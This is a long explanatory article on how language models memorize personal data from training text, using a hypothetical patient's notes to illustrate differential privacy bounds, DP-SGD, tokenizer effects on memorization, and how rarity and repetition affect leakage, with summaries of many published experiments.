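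One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and with some bits changed at random. The model then receives another such beginning and must predict the next bit. Suppose the only training example from a subpopulation is 0110100. The model might have to predict what follows 01 or what follows 01101, so it has to store every bit, including the errors, because one example doesn't show which bits are wrong.

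Brown and colleagues measure storage by how much someone who already knows the true distribution of the data could learn about the training set from the model. The measure therefore leaves out general knowledge. For n examples of d bits each, their tasks require the model to store a number of bits proportional to n × d. In the next-bit task, as the error approaches the minimum, the model must contain nearly all of this information about the singletons, the examples that are alone in their subpopulation. If there are as many subpopulations as examples and all are equally common, singletons make up about 37% of the data.

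The theory depends mostly on two conditions, that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and that the algorithm cannot separate them. If Anna Miller is the only patient in the data with Erdheim–Chester disease, nothing in the data shows that her work as a piano tuner is unrelated to the disease. Ten patients with ten different occupations would make this fairly clear, and an accurate model could then drop the occupations. In the tasks Brown and colleagues study, more data likewise leaves fewer singletons, and the model has to store less. Record numbers again fit the theory poorly, because a model can learn from thousands of other notes that these numbers don't predict illness.

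The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language. The proofs also show only that the model contains the information, not that an attacker can extract it efficiently. But in their experiments on artificial data, simple attacks on small classifiers recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

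### Differential privacy

If the best accuracy sometimes requires storing individual records, limiting that storage will sometimes cost accuracy. Differential privacy makes the limit precise. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

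$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

For example, D might include one of Anna Miller's notes and D′ leave it out, while S contains every model that would print the phone number in that note. If δ is zero, including the note can multiply the chance of training such a model by at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 2,981 when ε is 8.

Differential privacy must hold for every record and every dataset, whereas the counterfactual test averages over random datasets. The privacy guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, whatever prompts they use and whatever else they know.

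### How DP-SGD works

A model usually learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to predict those records better. A record the model predicts badly often has a large gradient, so one unusual record can strongly influence training. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, limits that influence.

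1. Pick records at random, each with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
3. Clip the gradients: if one is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every entry of the sum, and divide by the expected number of records, L.
5. Change the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.
6. After the last step, calculate the total privacy cost, ε and δ.

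Steps 3 and 4 together give the noisy gradient

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Suppose C is 1, σ is 4 and the gradient of Anna Miller's note has length 20. Clipping shrinks the gradient to length 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4, added to every entry, largely hides it. If a thousand notes push one parameter in the same direction, their total push can be hundreds of times larger than the noise, so the model can still learn what many records have in common.

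The privacy loss grows with each training step, and Abadi and colleagues found a tighter way to bound the total. In one of their examples, training takes 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 1/100,000. Their method gives a bound of 1.26 on epsilon, whereas the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training.

According to the long-tail argument, models need to store singletons to reach the best accuracy, and DP-SGD makes this hard. With ten equally likely labels, a model trained with an epsilon of 1.8 and a negligible delta can label a singleton correctly at most about 60% of the time, or six times the rate of guessing. Feldman calculates the effect on two hypothetical groups of patients, each containing 5,000 subpopulations. The error rises by about 1.5 percentage points above a minimum of 1.8% for the group with 50,000 examples, and by about 3.5 points above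 a minimum of 11.3% for the group with 10,000. Privacy therefore reduces accuracy more for smaller groups, and a survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), lists the amplification of existing biases among the drawbacks of DP-SGD.

### What the guarantee means for one number

Suppose one record contains a random nine-digit insurance number, and nothing else in the data gives any hint of it. Without that record, an attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves that when δ is zero, access to the model can multiply the chance of the best blind guess by at most e^ε. With an epsilon of 8, the chance is therefore at most

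$$10^{-9}\times e^{8}\approx 0.000003$$

or about 3 in a million.

A factor of nearly 3,000 is large, and the number stays fairly safe only because it was so hard to guess. If an attacker already knows the first five digits, the starting chance is 1 in 10,000 and the limit rises to 30%. For a birthday in a known year, the starting chance is 1 in 365 and the calculated limit is above 100%, so that limit rules nothing out. In membership inference, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data could become 99.97% sure. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large epsilon can therefore fail to prevent membership inference while still protecting rare secrets. It protects most quasi-identifiers, such as postcode areas and birthdays, less well than record numbers because they have far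 fewer possible values.

The limit also weakens quickly if the number occurs in several records. Removing each record can change the chance by a factor of up to e⁸, so removing two can change it by up to e¹⁶, or about 9 million, and removing three by up to e²⁴, or about 26 billion. Multiplying a chance of one in a billion by 26 billion gives 26. Since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee no longer limits the chance.

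### Delta and groups of records

The noise in DP-SGD follows a bell curve, and far out in the tails some results can be more than e^ε times as likely with a record as without it. Delta allows for these cases. Abadi and colleagues describe it as the probability that the guarantee without delta fails, and recommend a value below one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each record in full with probability delta would also satisfy the definition, although DP-SGD does not do this. With a million records and a delta of 1/100,000, such a procedure would publish about ten of them.

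For a secret that is hard to guess, delta can matter more than epsilon. With an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 1/100,000, the limit for the insurance number in one record rises from 3 to 13 in a million, and most of that is delta. Delta also grows with the number of records. If p₀ is the chance of a correct guess when none of the k records is in the data, applying the definition k times gives

$$p_k\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

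| Records with the number | Limit with ε = 8, δ = 0 | Limit with ε = 8, δ = 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 2 | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | none | none |

### Why the protected unit must be the patient

Anna Miller has forty notes, many of which repeat the same facts because of copy-forward. If each note counts as a separate record, an epsilon of 8 gives no useful protection to anything that appears in all forty. To bring the limit for a nine-digit number back to 3 in a million, the hospital would need an epsilon of 0.2 for each note. Even then, the delta term would be about 13,000 times as large as for one note.

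A guarantee for single notes thus has the same weakness as the counterfactual test. A model can thoroughly learn a sentence that appears in all forty notes without violating the guarantee. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) avoids this by considering only datasets with one record per person, but hospitals keep multiple notes per patient.

The hospital therefore needs to define D and D′ as datasets that differ by all of one patient's notes. DP-SGD then samples patients instead of notes and clips the combined gradient of each patient's notes. Anna Miller's forty notes could then influence a training step no more than a single note could before. According to *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020), McMahan and colleagues showed that guarantees for whole users are feasible with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

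Some facts also recur across patients. If Ruth Millichap attends the same hospital and her record lists her sister's insurance number, that number appears in two protected units. With an epsilon of 8 per patient and no delta, this raises the limit for the number from 3 in a million to 0.9%.

### Limits and actual leakage

These limits describe the worst case, and actual leakage can be much lower. Stock and colleagues fine-tuned language models with differential privacy and measured less leakage under their attack than their guarantee allowed.

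The limit also depends on how it is proved. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* gives a formula that uses a more detailed measure of privacy loss and doesn't need delta. Suppose every training step uses all the records, with enough noise for an epsilon of 8 and a delta of 1/100,000 by a standard conversion. The formula then limits the chance of guessing the insurance number in one record to about 4 in a million, compared with 13 in a million in the table.

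Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tested how close attacks on image classifiers can come to the theoretical limit. They assumed an attacker who knew every other training image and saw the noisy gradient at each step. An attack that used only the gradients began to work well at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small colour photographs. A better attack, which also used a list of candidate images that included the right one, came close to the limit. They also found that training runs with the same epsilon but different settings could differ significantly in how much an attacker could reconstruct, so epsilon alone is a poor way to predict which of two models will leak more.

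Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from using general patterns to infer facts about people. For example, a model trained with it could still predict patients' boroughs from their de-identified notes.

The same problem can affect identifiers that look random. If the hospital issues record numbers in order, a model might learn from other patients' notes that everyone who registered in a certain week has a number beginning with 66204. An attacker who knows that Anna Miller registered that week has only 100 numbers to try. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the model could have learned the pattern without her notes.

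## Experiments on how text is split into tokens

A privacy guarantee treats Anna Miller's phone number as one secret, but a model learns and prints it one token at a time. The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, which developers choose before training. If some ways of splitting text led to less memorization, a hospital could reduce leakage without removing anything from its notes.

Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) began this line of experiments in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*. They trained models on the same text, split using different numbers of BPE merges, and compared how much each model memorized. More merges give a larger vocabulary and split a sentence into fewer, longer tokens.

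### Larger vocabularies and stronger memorization

Kharitonov and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training it on random labels. They took 367,388 pairs of English sentences from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and replaced each pair's correct label with one of two labels chosen at random. Guessing gets half of these right, and a model can do better only by storing something about individual pairs. They trained three kinds of model for up to 500 passes through the data: an ordinary language model, a model that fills in missing tokens, and an encoder, which reads a whole text and assigns it a label.

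The encoder fitted about 87% of the random labels with a vocabulary of 611 entries and over 98% with 18,336, so its errors fell from about 48,000 pairs to fewer than 7,400. The other two models, which had more layers, started higher, at 94% and 97%, and both reached 100% as the vocabulary grew.

Kharitonov and colleagues also ran a membership inference test with the true labels instead of random ones, to see what models memorize when they could learn a rule instead. They trained the models on half of the pairs and held back the other half. The AUC of a simple threshold attack rose with vocabulary size for all three kinds of model. The models had also learned the task, since they labelled more than 78% of the unseen pairs correctly.

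Their third test is the closest to extraction. They trained language models on 14 million question-answer pairs, such as "where is the capital of argentina located" and "buenos aires". After 70 passes through the data, they prompted the models with 4 million of the questions and counted exact answers. The vocabularies ranged from 1,280 to 20,776 entries, and the share of correct answers rose with vocabulary size in both a smaller and a larger model. It also rose when they sampled 20 answers at random instead of taking the most likely ones. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorized that particular question, because another question in the data may have the same answer.

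A larger vocabulary also makes a model bigger, because the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every entry. To control for this, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a second set of models whose embeddings got shorter as the vocabulary grew. In the language model for the sentence pairs, each entry had 4,400 numbers with the smallest vocabulary and 260 with the largest, which kept the total at about 18.2 million parameters. The extra parameters explained part of the effect, but larger vocabularies still led to more memorization when the models were about the same size.

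### Why shorter sequences became the favoured explanation

More BPE merges add parameters, but they also change the text in three ways that could each explain the result. They remove redundancy, since BPE is a form of compression. They increase the number of distinct tokens, so a single unusual token may be enough to recognize an example. They also shorten the sequence.

Kharitonov and colleagues favoured the explanation that shorter sequences make memorization easier. The models they tested are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Transformers relate tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention, and useful attention patterns are hard to learn. With fewer tokens to relate, a model can rely more on its other parts, which are known to memorize well.

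One experiment tested the redundancy explanation by using every possible string of zeros and ones of a fixed length, each with a random label. This complete set has no redundancy to remove, yet the models still fitted more labels as the number of merges rose from 0 to 256.

One experiment tested the vocabulary explanation by enlarging the vocabulary without shortening the text, replacing each occurrence of a token such as "cat" at random with "cat1" or "cat2". As the vocabulary grew, the share of random labels that the model fitted fell sharply at first and recovered only when the vocabulary was large, whereas with BPE it rose throughout.

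They also repeated the test on random strings in which all tokens were equally frequent, because more merges make some tokens far more frequent than others. The effect remained. Then they kept the tokenizer fixed and gave the models more attention heads, each of which learns its own pattern of relations between tokens. Models with more heads fitted more random labels, as one would expect if attention were the bottleneck.

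This is reasonable evidence, but it works mostly by eliminating other explanations, and the case against vocabulary size is the weakest part. Replacing "cat" with two random variants enlarges the vocabulary, but it also requires the model to learn that the variants mean the same thing. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) duplicated all 16,000 entries of a vocabulary and found that a language model needed about 17% more training data to predict new text equally well. The effect was largest for rare tokens, probably because each copy received only half of an already small number of updates. This added difficulty could have hidden a benefit from the larger vocabulary in the 2021 experiment, but the 2024 study does not show that it did, because it measured prediction of new text rather than memorization.

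In the test with equally frequent tokens, too, the vocabulary grew as the strings got shorter, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two changes. None of the experiments shortened the strings while keeping the vocabulary the same size.

Morris and colleagues trained small models on sets of 4,096 random sequences and calculated how many bits each model stored. With sequences of 64 tokens, the set already contained more information than a model could hold, and the model stored about 2.3 million bits. With sequences of 256 tokens it stored about 2.4 million, so longer sequences did not reduce the total. When they varied the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 entries, the amount stored could be predicted from the number of parameters with an average error of about 2%.

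The two sets of results are compatible because the models did different tasks. The models Morris and colleagues trained had to predict every token, while most models in the 2021 study had to assign one label to a whole text. Shorter sequences may make it easier to tie a fact to a particular text without increasing the total amount a model can hold.

All the models in the 2021 study were small by today's standards, and so were their vocabularies. The models with a controlled number of parameters had between 1.8 million and 162 million, while current models have billions. For comparison, *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies of 32,768 entries for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

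Another experiment, on translation between English and Dutch, used vocabularies closer to these sizes, with 10,000 to 80,000 merges for each language. Membership inference again became easier as the vocabulary grew, even though the model with the smallest vocabulary trained for 100 passes through the data and the one with the largest for only 65.

### Whether the result applies to identifiers

Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that developers could choose a smaller vocabulary when memorization is undesirable, such as in public models trained on medical data. But vocabulary size affects the token length of a note and of the identifiers inside it differently. As a vocabulary grows, BPE adds entries for frequent strings, so common words merge while record numbers and rare surnames mostly stay split. Similarly, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that increasing the vocabulary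 from 32,000 to 128,000 entries shortened Arabic text considerably but made little difference to mathematics and computer code, which are full of symbols.

Tokenizers often split numbers by a fixed rule. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, reports that some always split numbers into single digits, some split them into groups of three, and others leave the split to the merging algorithm. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) explains that GPT-4's tokenizer allows at most three digits in a token. Under that rule, a ten-digit number takes at least four tokens, however large the vocabulary is.

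A larger vocabulary would therefore shorten Anna Miller's note but leave her phone number almost unchanged. The random-label test is similar, since the surrounding text got shorter while the label stayed the same size. The test suggests a larger vocabulary could make it easier for a model to connect the number with her. However, a random label contains one bit of information and a random ten-digit number about 33, so the effect may not be the same. If the length of the identifier itself is what matters, a larger vocabulary would change little.

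Splitting numbers into fragments does not seem to stop models from memorizing them. Neel and Chang report that models memorize nouns, names and numbers much faster than verbs or adjectives, although the difference disappears with enough training.

If a surname such as Millichap becomes a single token, the model needs one prediction for it instead of six, but it may have seen that token only a few times. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that larger vocabularies make rare tokens even rarer. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), 97.6% of tokens received more than 100 updates in training with a vocabulary of 32,768, but only 7.3% did with a vocabulary of about 2.1 million.

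Since rare tokens suffered most in the duplication experiment, a model might learn less about a surname with its own rare token than about one made of familiar pieces. Auditors can also use rare tokens to build planted test records, and *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) argues that the vocabulary can reveal what was in the tokenizer's training data.

### A ten-digit number as ten tokens or four

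Suppose one tokenizer splits a ten-digit number into single digits, and another splits it into three groups of three digits followed by a single digit. Suppose also that two models are trained on the same notes, one with each tokenizer, and both give every correct token a probability of 0.9.

| | Ten tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the number for a model that knows only that ten digits follow | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
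| Probability at 0.9 per token | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Attempts needed for a 90% chance of the number | 6 | 3 |
| Probability per token that gives a total of 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A probability of 0.9 per token means different things in the two columns, so it doesn't show that the finer split protects the number. A blind guess is right one time in ten for one digit and one time in a thousand for three, so the model with longer tokens has learned more per token. The models should be compared on the total probability each gives the whole number. If both gave it a total of 0.66, the patient would be equally exposed under either tokenizer, although the averages per token would differ.

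The difference also depends on how the attacker generates text. If each model always prints its most likely token, both print the whole number every time, because 0.9 is higher than the probability of any alternative.

Even total probability needs a suitable baseline. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. Their scores on English web text still varied with vocabulary size, and were best at about 24,000 entries. The scores were in bits per byte, a common measure based on a text's total probability and its length in bytes.

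An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,768 entries that splits the ten-digit number into ten tokens gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁵⁰. One with 200,019 entries that splits it into four gives it about 1 in 2⁷⁰. If both models gave the number the same probability after training, the first would appear to have learned roughly 80 bits more about it, though most of that is the general knowledge that digits follow a dialling code.

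A better baseline is a model trained on the same notes except this patient's, as in the counterfactual test. If that model has learned only the format of phone numbers, it gives the correct number a probability of about 1 in 10 billion under either tokenizer.

### Measures that count tokens

Many memorization tests check whether a model can reproduce a fixed number of tokens exactly. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a threshold of 32 tokens, and *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) measures the share of 50-token passages that a model reproduces. The amount of text these tests cover depends on the tokenizer.

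A test that requires an exact match of 30 tokens covers about 90 characters if tokens average three characters, and about 150 if they average five. In a long string of digits, it covers 30 digits if each is its own token, but 90 if the tokenizer groups them in threes. A model with longer tokens has to reproduce more text to pass, so it can appear to memorize less than a model with shorter tokens even if both have stored the same passages. Kharitonov and colleagues avoided this problem by counting whole labels and whole answers.

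Prompt length introduces another bias. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data when the prompt contains more tokens of the original text. A 50-token prompt contains more text under a tokenizer with longer tokens, which could make extraction easier. The two biases can therefore have opposite effects, and a comparison between models with different tokenizers should fix the lengths of the prompt and the target in characters or words.

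A 30-token match is also too long for most identifiers. A ten-digit phone number takes four to ten tokens, so the test counts it as memorized only if the model also reproduces at least 20 tokens of the surrounding text. If a model prints Anna Miller's phone number correctly but then writes "record number" where her note has "record no.", the test may detect no memorization. It could, however, count a standard hospital disclaimer as memorized, even though the disclaimer reveals nothing about anyone.

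*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models memorize the tokens of a random string in no particular order, so tests that look for unbroken runs can miss partly stored strings and underestimate what a model has memorized. For identifiers, it is better to check whether the model produces the exact value, regardless of its length in tokens, and to record the total probability the model assigns to that value.

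### Medical text in four languages

In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026) looked for effects of tokenization by comparing languages. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 medical texts in English, Spanish, French and Italian. To test extraction, they gave text-generating models the first few words of training passages and counted how many different passages the models reproduced exactly or almost exactly. They tested membership inference on separate models that sorted the texts by length.

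| Language | Passages extracted with five-word prompts | AUC of membership inference | Average word length in letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | under 1,000 | 0.569 | 5.42 |
| Spanish | over 6,000 | 0.497 | 5.08 |
| French | about 1,200 | 0.521 | 4.81 |
| Italian | over 8,000 | 0.553 | 5.55 |

With longer prompts, the number of extracted passages rose to over 13,000 in Italian, about 7,000 in Spanish and 2,700 in French. The AUCs are all close to 0.5, and the languages rank differently by AUC than by passages extracted. English has the highest AUC but the fewest passages extracted with short prompts, while Spanish has the second most passages but an AUC no better than chance.

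Mishra and colleagues conclude that leakage increases with the redundancy of a language and with "tokenization granularity". But they used average word length as a stand-in for token counts, and by that measure English should have been close to Italian in the extraction test. Redundancy does not fit well either, because the French texts were more redundant than the Spanish ones but yielded far fewer passages. With six linguistic measures and only four languages, some measure is likely to match almost any ranking of the languages.

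The larger problem is that each language had its own base model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tokenization. The English model was DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and the others came from different developers. The models differed in their original training data as well as their tokenizers, and any of these differences could explain why one reproduced eight times as many passages as another. The texts were also translated medical documents rather than patient records, so the counts do not measure how much personal data would leak. The experiment is still a good reason to test models in the language a hospital uses.

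### Tests on passwords and keys

A literature search found no experiment that measured how digit splitting, the fragmentation of names, byte-level models or randomized tokenization affects the extraction of personal data. The closest experiment concerns passwords and keys that programmers accidentally leave in public code. In *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-1B, a language model with public training data. They sampled 240,000 sequences from those data, of which the model reproduced 847 perfectly. They manually labelled 102 of these 847 as containing random-looking secrets.

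Chen and colleagues think BPE is partly responsible. Their argument relies on entropy, which is high when a text uses many different units about equally often. The secrets had higher entropy than ordinary text when measured in characters (6.09 bits compared with 4.74), but lower entropy when measured in tokens (8.08 compared with 11.18). An earlier study found that models memorize low-entropy token sequences more easily, so Chen and colleagues argue that BPE makes some secrets easier to memorize than they look.

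Part of this gap comes from the size of the samples. The secrets contained only 1,047 different tokens, so their token entropy could not exceed about 10 bits even if all were equally common. The ordinary text contained 47,945 different tokens, so its entropy could be much higher. Among the sequences that the model reproduced perfectly, the secrets had a higher token entropy than the rest (8.08 compared with 7.33).

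The evidence on entropy also conflicts. In experiments on random strings, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* found that models memorized higher-entropy strings faster. Tokens in low-entropy strings were easier to guess at the start, but the model then took longer to learn those strings exactly.

Chen and colleagues propose splitting secrets into single characters, as some tokenizers split numbers into digits. They neither tested whether this reduces extraction nor trained the same model with two tokenizers. They built three new tokenizers with vocabularies of 39,367 to 93,987 entries. The gap between secrets and ordinary text widened slightly as the vocabulary grew, but this describes only the tokenized text, because they trained no model on it.

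Byte-level models would split every identifier, rare or common, into units from the same small set. *Subword Embedding from Bytes Gains Privacy without Sacrificing Accuracy and Complexity* (2024) tests a related idea in federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. The attacks it considers reconstruct text during training, so it does not show whether a finished model would reveal less.

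Randomized tokenization would split the name Millichap in different ways as the model passes through the data. This might make it harder for the model to learn one exact sequence, or it might teach the model to produce the name from several token sequences. Without an experiment, there is no good reason to prefer either prediction.

Such experiments are now easier to run, because researchers have released sets of models that differ mainly in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe one set in which the same 24-layer network was trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. The models also range in size from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, because their vocabularies differ. Still, researchers could fine-tune them on the same invented patient notes and compare the total probability each model gives to the phone numbers in those notes. The tokenizers in *TokSuite*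 also split numbers by different rules, so the same test could show whether splitting a number into single digits makes it harder to extract.

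## Experiments on rarity and repetition

Researchers often assume that the rarer something is in the training data, the more a model memorizes it. The long-tail argument gives one reason to expect this, since the most accurate model may have to store examples that occur only once. Anna Miller's phone number, which is in one note, would then be at greater risk than her diagnosis, which is in forty.

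Experiments support the assumption under some measures of memorization and contradict it under others. Some experiments measure how much training on a text raises its probability, others measure how high that probability is after training, and others test whether the model reproduces the text word for word. The same rare text can rank high on one measure and low on another.

### How much training raises a text's probability

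Morris and colleagues measure unintended memorization in bits. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and a text with probability p then takes up about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model, θ̂, with a reference model, θ, which stands for general knowledge of the language and has usually trained on much more data. The memorization of a text x is the number of bits the trained model saves:

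$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\;p(x\mid\theta)\}}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

If the reference model gives a text a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in a thousand, the score is about 10 bits. If the reference model predicts the text at least as well as the trained one, the score is zero.

"How much do language models memorize?" estimates that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from experiments on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so every bit the model saves in encoding them counts as memorization.

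To see which texts use up this capacity, they trained a model with 20 million parameters on more deduplicated English web text than it could store. Among the sequences with a positive score, those with rarer words had clearly higher scores. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew tokens. The sequence with the rarest words, a Japanese advertisement for a hostel, had the third-highest score, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

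This is the best evidence for the common claim, but it has limits. Nearly all the rare words came from foreign languages, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would treat a rare surname in an English note. Even among the twenty sequences with the rarest words, scores ranged from 0.19 to 2.98. Each sequence occurred only once in the data, but the model saw it many times during training, and thousands of times if training ran for a million steps, as in the paper's experiments on random strings.

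The measure itself also favours text that is hard to predict at first, as rare text tends to be, because its probability has more room to rise. A text to which the reference model already gives a probability of 0.5 can gain at most one bit, while six random digits can gain about 20.

Rare examples are often unusual in other ways too, which may be why models memorize them. Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues tested this on medical images in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*. They fine-tuned models with and without particular images and compared the error on each image. The rarest class of image was not the most memorized. In a dataset with equally large classes, converting images to greyscale raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. When they made the same change to two classes of similar rarity, one class's score rose and the other's fell. How much an image stood out therefore affected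 memorization separately from how rare its class was.

These results are for images and may not hold for patient notes. A possible parallel in text is the news article written entirely in capitals, which scored high in the counterfactual test. Similarly, a note about a common complaint could stand out because of how a doctor typed it, while a note about a rare disease might follow the usual template.

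Studies of image generators also disagree about which examples are most at risk. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports more memorization of trucks and cars, whose pictures vary a lot, than of ships and planes, whose pictures are more alike. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues the opposite, that models are more likely to memorize typical examples, and reports that models trained on data with rare classes began to memorize later.

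### How probable rare text becomes

*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) presents a training method with adjustable pressure to memorize. It mixes the ordinary training loss with a second loss that exaggerates differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens. The second loss is heavy whenever a wrong token scores higher than the right one. A parameter, α, sets the weight of the second loss, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1.

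The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, at several values of α. They then sorted training sequences into three equal groups by the average frequency of their tokens. For each sequence, they gave the model 32 tokens and measured its loss on the next 16. A lower loss means the model assigned the correct continuation a higher probability.

| Token frequency | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Fall |
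|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Low | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Sequences of rare tokens gained most from the extra pressure but still had the highest loss. Common sequences reached any given loss under weaker pressure. The table therefore supports both the claim that rare text gains most and the claim that it is hardest to recall.

The paper does not state the units. If each figure is the natural logarithm of the total probability over 16 tokens, the extra pressure made a typical rare continuation about 1,200 times as likely and a typical common one about 180 times as likely. The rare one would still have a probability of only about one in 8 trillion and the common one about one in 660 billion, so an attacker could not extract either by sampling.

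There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The middle group had a lower loss than the most frequent one, so loss does not rise steadily with rarity. Zhang and Emami also report no losses for unseen text of the same rarity, so some of the improvement may come from better general prediction. One of their own checks suggests this. On a separate set of sentences, they compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, between unseen and seen examples. The gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α rose from 0 to 1. They interpret this as stronger memorization, but memorizing the seen sentences should have widened the gap.

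Other evidence suggests that models take longer to learn rare tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a separate set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed high, then dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the midpoint of the drop its learning time. On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few words of context earlier than those that required a long passage.

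The model had not trained on these texts, so the result is about learning to predict language in general and doesn't show that models later memorize rare records. It helps explain why rare text starts with a low probability, which training can then raise a lot.

Both studies also measure token rarity, by which Anna Miller's phone number is common.

### Which texts a model reproduces exactly

When memorization is measured by exact recall, the most memorized texts are often fairly ordinary. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models for one pass over a million sequences from each of six collections, including emails, web pages, books and computer code. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a sequence and had it continue by always choosing the most likely token. A sequence counted as memorized if the model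 produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They excluded sequences the original model could already complete.

The share of sequences that Pythia-1.4B, one of the models, memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for emails. On average, the memorized sequences were easier to compress than the others, and the model had already predicted them better before fine-tuning. This held even after the researchers excluded exact and near duplicates.

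Borkar and colleagues then compared each memorized sequence with sequences that had been about equally hard for the original model to predict and that it had learned about equally fast in a single training step. In most collections, the memorized sequences shared far more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. For example, among the mathematics pages that the model learned fastest, the median number of matches was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the comparison sequences.

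The emails were an exception, perhaps because most of them share headers and disclaimers. But when the researchers counted longer phrases of 32 tokens, the memorized emails overlapped more with the rest of the data too. Repeated passages can therefore matter even in a text that occurs only once.

The models also memorized some text that was hard to learn. In the chat logs, between 21% and 26% of the memorized sequences, depending on the model, had improved unusually slowly in the single-step test. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports that giving rare words more weight in training reduced verbatim copying.

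Tests that look for copied passages of at least 50 tokens tend to miss short identifiers, but they catch some texts that occur only once in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined such passages from open models. When the model Comma generated text without a prompt, 18% of the copied passages began with 50 tokens that occurred once in its training data, and 40% began with 50 tokens that occurred at least 100 times. Most text in a large corpus occurs only once, so a given text that occurs once is much less likely to leak than a heavily repeated one.

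Apparent memorization of text that occurs only once can be misleading. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reports that most text that models seem to have memorized from a few copies has near-duplicates in the data or follows a template. It also notes that models need at least a few dozen copies to memorize random strings planted in training data.

### A large gain without extraction

These findings are compatible, because a string can become much more likely and still be very unlikely. Suppose a researcher trains one model on all of a hospital's notes and another on all the notes except Anna Miller's. The researcher then gives both models the start of one of her notes and measures the probability of three possible continuations. The numbers are invented.

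| Continuation | Without her notes | With her notes | Gain | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last six digits of her phone number, in one note | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 9.0 bits | about 4,500 |
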